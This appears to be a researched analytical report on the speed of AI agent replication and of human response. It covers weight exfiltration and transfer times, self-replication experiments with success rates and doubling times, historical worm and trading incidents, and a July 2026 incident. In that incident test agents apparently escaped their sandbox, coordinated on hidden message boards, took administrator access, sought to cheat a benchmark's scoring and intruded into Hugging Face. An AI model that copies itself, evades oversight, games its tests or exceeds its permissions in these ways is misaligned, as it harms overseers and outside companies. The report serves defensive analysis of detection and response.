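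The Bun port offers a rough check. Three engineers working for a year put in about 750 workdays, and the agents did the equivalent in 11 days, or about 68 workdays a day. With 64 agents, that is just over one workday per agent per day, compared with 24 in the undiscounted example. At that rate, a thousand agents would do about 1,070 workdays a day, if the larger group were as efficient. The shortfall from 24 comes mostly from checking and waiting, and a less careful project could skip some of both.

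How much such limits will matter for AI research is disputed. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubled pace at Anthropic rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because extra AI labor has already raised the pace without a shortage of computing power for experiments holding it back. He still thinks a shortage could slow research later.

How much a harmful agent gains from working in parallel depends on its task. Developing a new weapon takes many steps that must be done in order, while trying stolen passwords at a thousand companies is a thousand separate jobs, so Amdahl's law hardly applies to it, and one success may be enough. Failed attempts do little to hinder an attacker if nobody notices them, but each one that sets off an alarm can help defenders detect the attack sooner.

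If people take four hours to respond, the thousand agents in the example do about 1,500 workdays of work on independent tasks before people stop them. On a single project where 1% of the steps must be done one after another, they do about 140 workdays of work.

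## Tests and estimates of how fast an AI model can be copied

Starting a thousand agents through an existing service would take only seconds, because the model's weights are already loaded in the chips' memory and each new agent is another session with its own instructions.

Copying the weights themselves takes longer, because a person or an AI agent has to obtain them, move them, get suitable chips and start a working copy. The new copy can then run outside the developer's control.

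### Obtaining the weights

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model can't normally read its own weights. The model takes in and produces text, and this process doesn't give it access to the file that holds the weights. An agent that can run commands on the machine storing that file could copy it like any other file. Many agents can't do this because they work on one computer and send their requests to a model on the developer's servers.

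An agent doesn't need to steal the weights of an open-weight model, because the developer has published them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether agents could break into a server and set up a model there. In most successful attempts, the agent copied the weights from its own machine. In a few, it downloaded them from the public site Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested this.

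Developers usually keep the weights of the most capable models secret. To copy them, an agent or a thief would have to get past the developer's security, and none of the main replication tests of 2026 measured how long that takes. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, the agents copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of their own. An agent already working inside the company with wide permissions might need minutes, while an outsider might never succeed.

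### Moving the weights

The size of the file and the speed of the connection set a minimum for the transfer time:

transfer time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 / connection speed in bits per second.

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, since a byte is 8 bits. Copying them at 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds.

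| Model size | 10 gigabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters (27 GB) | 22 seconds | 4 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 122 billion parameters (119 GB) | 95 seconds | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters (1 TB) | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 5 trillion parameters (5 TB) | 67 minutes | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

The 119 GB file is the larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues used. The largest size is a guess at the size of a current frontier model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. Storing the model at two bytes per parameter would double all the times in the table, and storing it at half a byte would halve them, usually with some loss of quality. Real transfers take longer because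 other traffic shares the connection.

A company trying to stop a theft must act before the transfer ends, even if nobody runs the stolen copy until months later. If five terabytes are leaving at 1 gigabit per second, the company has 11 hours to notice and cut the connection. It can gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. Air and colleagues list large file transfers among the signs of a self-replicating agent, but add that such transfers are routine where people work with AI models.

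### The chips each copy needs

A copy runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip, has 80 GB of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them to hold its weights, plus memory for the text it is processing.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, cite prices of roughly $25,000 to $40,000 for chips of this class, so the 13 chips would cost $325,000 to $520,000. Six of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, with 192 GB each, could hold the same model and would cost about $180,000 to $240,000. A five-terabyte model would need 27 of the newer chips, costing up to $1.1 million.

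Renting chips costs far less at first than buying them. Air and colleagues price two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so the 13 needed for one copy would cost about $33 to $52 an hour. A stolen bank card could cover that for a while. A thousand separate copies would need 13,000 chips and cost up to $52,000 an hour, and few customers could place an order that size without attracting attention.

One copy of a model's weights can serve many agents at once, so chips limit the number of separate copies more tightly than the number of agents. The separate copies matter most to defenders, who have to find and stop each one.

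Small models can also run on household devices, but very slowly. In one experiment described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each according to Nolan. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes, and an agent that needed a hundred such answers to take over its next device would spend three days generating them.

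### From separate skills to whole copies

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, introduced RepliBench, a benchmark that divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the computers that hold them, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping access to those computers. The RepliBench paper reports that in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

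In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 were most successful at obtaining computers and money, and struggled to set up copies and keep access. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. RepliBench scored each skill separately, so its scores don't measure how long it takes to make a whole copy.

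Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in May 2026. Each agent had to find a weakness in a web application, use it to take over the server, install a model there and check that the model answered. The table leaves out attempts in which the agent refused the task.

| Model behind the agent | Model it copied | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) |
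| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) |

Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had a success rate of only 6%. Developers have since replaced all these models with better ones, so current success rates are probably higher.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In a separate trial, the researchers gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. Without human help, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, the new copy copied itself to one in Finland, and that copy copied itself to one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Moving a model of this size takes a few minutes at 1 gigabit per second, so the agents probably spent most of the time breaking in, installing software and starting the model.

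Many attempts also failed at the step of starting the model. Qwen3.6-27B moved its weights to the target in 27 attempts but got the copy running in 16. GPT-5.4 moved the weights in 29 attempts and got a copy running in 12. The larger Qwen model more often failed earlier, when the agent that had broken in had to hand the copying over to a second agent.

Guan and colleagues compared copying an agent with copying its model. They gave an agent full control of a machine with a suitable chip and asked it to start a new agent there. The agent succeeded in 93.8% of 32 attempts when the new agent could use an existing model service. It succeeded in 68.8% when it also had to get the model running on the new machine.

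### What the tests supplied

Air and colleagues gave the agents the address of each target. Each target had the chips and disk space to run the model, no defences, one planted weakness that was easy to exploit, and login details stored where an intruder could read them. A real agent would have to find such a machine first, and the machine's owner might be watching. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert who had no part in the study, said he knew of nobody who had done this outside a laboratory with a locally run language model.

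Guan and colleagues released an AI-driven worm into a larger, isolated network of 33 simulated machines, in 15 runs of seven days each. The worm used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine, and it copied its agent program to 20.4 machines on average. Every machine had at least one weakness, and none had security software. The agents also had ready-made tools for installing themselves, because the model kept making mistakes without them.

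The copies in those seven-day runs didn't carry the model with them but sent their requests to a shared pool of 30 chips, which the researchers provided so that they could run many trials at once. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm that had to set up its own model servers might spread more slowly. But they also left out features for avoiding detection, which a real attacker would probably want.

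Zhou and Freeman's copying test used eight cloud machines simulating Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, was the only open-weight model that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The simulated devices required no login and were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and didn't show self-replication. He is right that the devices couldn't have kept the process going without that server. The test is better evidence that a capable model can install smaller ones on unfamiliar machines. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. According to The Dispute Index, they call this a rough estimate.

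In all three of these 2026 studies, the researchers told the agents to spread. As of late 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer.

### From one copy to many

A copying time of an hour doesn't mean that the number of copies doubles every hour, because many attempts fail. Suppose every copy makes one attempt an hour and a share p of attempts succeed. The number of copies is then multiplied by 1 + p each hour, and

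doubling time in hours = ln 2 / ln(1 + p).

The doubling time is about 1.2 hours at Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%. It is 2.4 hours at 33% and about 12 hours at 6%, the rate at which the larger Qwen model succeeded on the third machine in a chain. After a day, the doubling model gives about a million copies at the 81% rate and four at the 6% rate.

These doubling times assume an endless supply of easy targets with suitable chips. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested gained only about three machines a day on average. Its growth was roughly linear at first, and slowed as the remaining machines became harder to break into. Zhou and Freeman expect a small model spreading through household devices to have a doubling time of days. Current evidence on spread through strangers' machines therefore fits the weeks scenario better than the hours scenario, although a better model could spread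 considerably faster.

### Which step sets the pace

Finding a server to run on is probably the slowest step in copying a small open-weight model. The weights are free, and transferring them takes minutes on a good connection. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is likely to be finding servers that have suitable chips, can be reached over the internet and are insecure enough to break into. Once an agent controls such a server, it spends more time installing and starting the model than transferring the weights.

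Getting past the developer's security is probably the slowest step in copying a frontier model. The next constraint is finding hardware to run it. A five-terabyte model needs dozens of chips with fast connections between them, which usually means renting from a cloud company or taking over machines whose owner will notice. A thief could move the weights in less than a day and still have no computer that can run them.

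A frontier agent could avoid both obstacles by installing an open-weight model to carry on its work instead of copying its own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 installed such a model in 81% of its attempts. The replacement would be less capable, but the developer couldn't stop it by shutting down the original.

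## Records of automated trading, computer worms and network intrusions

Automated systems were acting faster than their supervisors could respond long before AI agents existed, and investigators have reconstructed some of these cases almost to the second. In the oldest cases, trading programs and worms followed fixed rules and acted faster than any current agent does.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

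At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with US share prices already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the regulators' joint report on that day's trading. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of that size.

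In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied a crash in which the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23. They used records that identify the account behind every trade, and concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse.

The fall ended at 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, and the safeguard's limit was six points (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). After the pause, the price rose 40 points in three minutes. The mutual fund company's program, which had set off the crash, kept selling until about 2:51, so the market recovered without anyone finding or stopping it.

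The pause may not fully explain why the E-mini stopped falling. Duffy was the executive chairman of CME's parent company and had an obvious interest in showing Congress that its controls worked. His best evidence is that share prices, which had no such safeguard, kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. But by his own account, buyers returned at the lowest price, apparently just before the pause began. Kirilenko and colleagues nevertheless recommend wider use of short pauses.

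Automatic pauses contributed to the disruption in the share market. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Many of these systems stopped at about the same time, and some firms then withdrew altogether, which left few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, once people had checked their data and returned to the market. The exchanges cancelled the extreme trades after the close. The overall market never fell far enough to trigger market-wide trading halts.

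### Knight Capital and the speed of payments

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market over 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to an incomplete software update.

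A technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not tested the function afterwards. Power Peg made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, from 212 customer orders.

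Knight had a chance to prevent all of this, because its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Staff didn't usually read messages of that type. When the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Technicians searched for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

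People noticed the trouble almost immediately but apparently spent much of the 45 minutes diagnosing it. Knight could have disconnected the system first and diagnosed it later, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to the software that sent the orders. Knight's unwanted positions finally reached about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic trigger at that limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss, and one of Knight's trading groups already had something similar for some of its strategies.

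Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed the system involved but did not look broadly at whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the flash crash because share trading leaves time to do so. Instant payment systems, however, move money between bank accounts within seconds, and the recipient can send it on before anyone complains. If an AI agent has permission to make such payments, the bank can realistically stop a bad one only by using software that checks it beforehand.

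### SQL Slammer

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft database software. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many users had not installed it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

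Slammer spread this fast because the whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet. An infected machine could send copies to random addresses as quickly as its connection allowed, without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for each address to answer, and its doubling time was 37 minutes.

At Slammer's early rate of one doubling every 8.5 seconds, a single infected machine would become 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. The worm slowed down after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled many of the networks it was using. A logistic curve fits the early spread very well, but limited bandwidth then slowed the worm before a shortage of targets could.

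Within an hour, many network operators began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes this as a quick response under ideal conditions, since Slammer's packets were easy to recognize and used a channel that little other traffic needed. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. A response within an hour would have made a difference against Code Red, because the number of infected machines would have doubled less than twice in that time.

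Slammer had no destructive code, but it overloaded networks, which put cash machines out of action and led airlines to cancel flights. The heavy traffic also made it easy to find. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. They concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

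### WannaCry, a worm stopped partway

The WannaCry worm spread on 12 May 2017, locking the files on infected computers and demanding a ransom. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the worm by accident, which prevented greater damage.

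Hutchins described the day in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). The attack began at about 9 a.m. British time. He came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m., obtained a copy of the program and saw it try to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address to count the infected machines, as he had done with thousands of others. WannaCry was written to shut down if that address answered, so his registration worked as a kill switch. An employee first told him, mistakenly, that registering the address had caused the program to lock the files, and he found out only in the evening that it had stopped the attack.

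The response therefore took between five and a half and nine and a half hours. The National Audit Office says the kill switch was activated in the evening, possibly because that is when people understood its effect. Most of the delay came before Hutchins looked at the program. Registering the address was quick, and he didn't need anyone's permission to do it.

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Hutchins writes that the kill switch stopped the WannaCry worm from locking files but not from copying itself, and he cites an estimate that it reached 3 to 16 million computers. By 15 May, a version that checked a different address was circulating. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the firm registered that address too, and that this also worked. Whoever changed the address could have removed the check instead, and registering an address would not have stopped that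 version.

The National Health Service in England responded more slowly than Hutchins. It declared a major incident at 4 p.m., about seven hours after the attack began, and took over coordination at 6:45 p.m. The health department had a plan for cyberattacks but had never tested it locally, so it was unclear who should lead. Many hospitals had no email, because the worm had disabled it or staff had switched it off as a precaution, so people used WhatsApp on their own phones. At least 80 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, had some disruption, including 46 that were not infected. Some of the 46 had shut down their own systems because central advice came too late.

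### Breakout time and detection time

Worms attack whatever they can reach, but in a targeted intrusion, criminals or spies break into one organization, usually through one computer or stolen account, and then look for a way to the rest of the network. "Breakout time" is security companies' term for the time from the first entry to reaching the next system. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average breakout time was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds. It calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the thieves were taking data within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

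Defenders are often much slower. According to MalwareTech, security software may raise an alert within seconds, but containing the attack can take days because an analyst has to check that the alert is real and declare an incident, and then other departments discuss what to do. Faster detection therefore helps less than vendors suggest. If an organization needs 30 minutes to lock an intruder out, the average attacker gets away even when software detects the break-in within a millisecond.

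Hutchins recommends that security software immediately disconnect a computer and lock the accounts used on it when it raises a type of alert that is rarely false. Most security software can already do this. Organizations often leave the feature off because it interrupts people's work, even though they could easily reconnect a computer after a false alarm.

Almost everyone who publishes figures on intrusions also sells protection against them. CrowdStrike is a security vendor, and its averages cover only the intrusions it observed. Hutchins accepts its breakout times but rejects AI as the explanation, because the times were already falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* objects that he trusts one number from CrowdStrike's announcement and dismisses another, an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks, when both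 come from the same data. The post also argues that his main evidence, which comes from his own view into criminals' systems, is just as hard for outsiders to check. Hutchins also seems to have a tie to a vendor, since *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), a post on the security firm Expel's site, gives Hutchins's title as Principal Threat Researcher.

The 29-minute average breakout time is useful for judging whether a response is quick enough, even though it is unclear whether AI caused the decline. The cause matters mainly for estimating how much further breakout times will fall.

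### Intrusions run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign, investigated it and published the findings itself, and the blog flyingpenguin complains that nobody else has corroborated them.

Even if the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, the campaign's speed also depends on how long people took over the rest. If they work at their usual pace and the agent waits for them each time, Amdahl's law limits the whole campaign to between five and ten times the speed of an entirely human one. This assumes that the percentages refer to the time the work would have taken people. The limit no longer applies once the attackers stop checking what the agent does.

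In a later case, the attacker needed very little skill. According to flyingpenguin, the research group OALABS published the complete session logs of an amateur in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least fourteen companies. He typed instructions as short as "recon this" and told the models that he was an authorized tester. The logs are better evidence than the espionage report because anyone can read them. They show that an amateur can do the work, but they don't establish how quickly.

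Timings from controlled tests are scarce too. Marcus Hutchins writes on MalwareTech that Claude Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts when AISI tested it, but AISI gave no times. The network had no defenders, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Hutchins calculated that each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000 and thought a criminal could hire people for less. flyingpenguin replied that criminals couldn't buy Mythos Preview, and that much cheaper models had reproduced some of the flaws it found.

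*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025, argued that AI agents already automated attacks "at machine speed and global scale". Hutchins responds to the general claim by calling generative AI one of the slowest forms of automation. He writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. Both descriptions can be right, since an agent may be far slower than a worm and still much faster than a person at a keyboard.

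### What carries over to AI agents

Slammer, WannaCry and Power Peg were fast partly because they were simple. Each repeated one action, so one countermeasure worked against every copy, and none of them could detect the countermeasure and switch to another method. WannaCry, for example, needed a person to give it a new address.

At the best success rate that Air and colleagues measured, the number of copies of an AI agent would double about every 1.2 hours, roughly 500 times slower than Slammer. A response within an hour, which was useless against Slammer, would come before the copies had doubled once. But the AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues tested worked out a separate attack for each machine, so no single filter or fix would have stopped it, and responders to such a worm would probably need to act more than once.

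An agent could also combine the two kinds of speed by writing a simple worm, releasing it and rewriting it when defenders block it. Hutchins thinks an ordinary script could navigate most company networks. If so, the agent's slowness would hardly matter during the attack, and defenders would need both an automatic response to the worm and a way to stop the agent from producing new worms.

CME's five-second pause is a less reliable model for stopping an agent. It helped because traders did not want to sell at absurd prices and needed only a moment to reconsider. An agent pursuing a harmful goal would still have that goal five seconds later, so a pause would help only if defenders used it to cut off the agent's access. Knight's staff could have disconnected their own system from the first minute, but they kept it connected while they looked for the fault.

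## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, day by day

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies later published timelines that date some events to the minute. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two and a half days after they first took data from its systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests nearly twelve days after its agents reached the internet.

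The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

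OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

### Warnings from May to early July

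The agents had begun communicating two months earlier, during training, through a shared server that supplied them with software. On 12 May one agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and others soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the server as a message board and saw agents going online without permission.

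On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff investigated, traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and found the message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, lists this among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its own report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

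The agents then used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found that the agents had administrator control. The responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the server offline that day, and had a rebuilt one running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. On-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

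The repair lasted less than two days. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, about three hours after the earliest run that METR later studied began. By that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had erased the old messages, but it had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board was in use. It later found that training had rewarded this kind of unauthorized cooperation.

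### The two timelines

The table combines the accounts by OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face. All times are in UTC.

| Date | Agents | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Reach the internet at 00:06 and open the main message board at about 23:00 | No recorded response |
| 9 July | Begin the actions that Hugging Face later logs, and start assigning one another work | No recorded response |
| 10 July | Share working Hugging Face logins | No recorded response |
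| 11 July | Take the first data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and run their own commands there at 16:07 | Hugging Face's security tools produce signals during the attack, but nobody puts them together |
| 12 July | Many stop at about 01:30, while others extend their access | No recorded response |
| 13 July | Take their last logged action against Hugging Face at 14:14 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
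| 16–17 July | Remain a threat inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems | OpenAI gets an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Lose their administrator accounts | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym and connects the two incidents |
| 23–29 July | One version of the research model's family is still running | OpenAI reports the family shut down on 23 July, then finds and stops the remaining version on 29 July |

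### How quickly the agents organized

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly ten a minute. A person reading one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 24 working days to read them all.

The agents organized themselves, developing their own conventions for claiming work, asking others to hold off and vetoing plans. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of another agent with the same task and began giving out assignments. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

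Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own test results but would give the group information. An agent working alone could not have run some of these experiments, because it would have lost its only chance at the task.

The group also changed direction quickly. Agents posted live Hugging Face credentials on the board 26 minutes after first extracting data from the company's systems. At that point, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR tracked through this period eventually joined, some perhaps only briefly. In total, about 700 agents took part.

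OpenAI reports that the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates their first administrator access to 22:43 on 11 July, about six and a half hours after their first command. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over the whole campaign, 7,677 of them on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute that day.

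The agents worked quickly but showed poor judgment. They duplicated one another's work and sometimes clashed over shared tools. Within hours of opening the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, they spent the following days looking for a way around the nonexistent check and attacked another company in the process.

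The incident is strong evidence that agents can form a large working group within hours without anyone planning it, but weaker evidence that such a group can carry out a long and difficult plan.

### How the attack on Hugging Face ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but it thinks an unexpected outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack, so the stop was probably luck rather than a countermeasure.

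Activity fell sharply afterwards. The loss of the coordinators may have contributed, but many ordinary agents had stopped too, and the group had found nothing useful about the scoring. The remaining agents kept working until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI system that looks for patterns in security data first revealed the attack. But according to noze, several tools had produced signals during the attack, and the company's systems had rated their severity too low. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the on-call team got no alert. Much of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

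The containment probably happened on 13 July, when the agents' transcripts show them losing access. TechTrenches dates it to 16 July, the day of the disclosure.

Hugging Face also had trouble working out what the agents had done. It first gave the records to commercial AI models, which refused to analyse them because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that AI agents greatly increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

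### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. Responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine that supported the test environment. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the tests, an agent solved one of its assigned challenges.

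In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own incident response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

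By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. OpenAI's shutdown protected its own network and prevented further attacks from these tests, but Hugging Face had already had to stop the first attack without OpenAI's help.

### Detection, decision and execution times

The agents first took data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July. Their last recorded action came 57 hours and 36 minutes after that, at 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face has not published exactly when its staff recognized the attack, but it said in its disclosure on Thursday 16 July that this happened "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, staff took at least 43 hours to detect the attack, and at most about 14 more to decide on a response and carry it out.

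The timing for OpenAI starts at 00:06 on 8 July, when its agents reached the internet after the rebuild. The alert came 11 days and 12 hours later. Part of the next five and a half hours also counts as detection, because staff had to understand the alert before they could decide what to do. The table counts the deletion of the last recorded administrator account, at 00:55 on 20 July, as the end of the response.

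| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | At least 43 hours | About 11 days 12 hours |
| Decision | At most 14 hours, including execution | At most 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Execution | Included in decision | About 7 hours 18 minutes |
| Whole response | About 58 hours | About 12 days 1 hour |

Detection therefore took at least three quarters of Hugging Face's response time and about 96% of OpenAI's. If OpenAI had stopped every test and deleted every account instantly, it would have saved about seven hours out of twelve days.

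The warning on 27 June makes the division less clear. The on-call staff understood much of what was happening that day, and they had the authority to recommend a stop. If that counts as detection, OpenAI detected the problem within about a day and then took 22 days to decide to stop the tests. In either case, the delay came from people not knowing about the danger or not understanding how serious it was, not from difficulty switching the tests off.

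A stop on 27 June would have come two weeks before the agents took any data from Hugging Face. It might not have prevented the attack, since the repair of 5 and 6 July failed almost as soon as testing resumed. OpenAI would also have had to work out why its agents kept looking for ways to communicate and get online.

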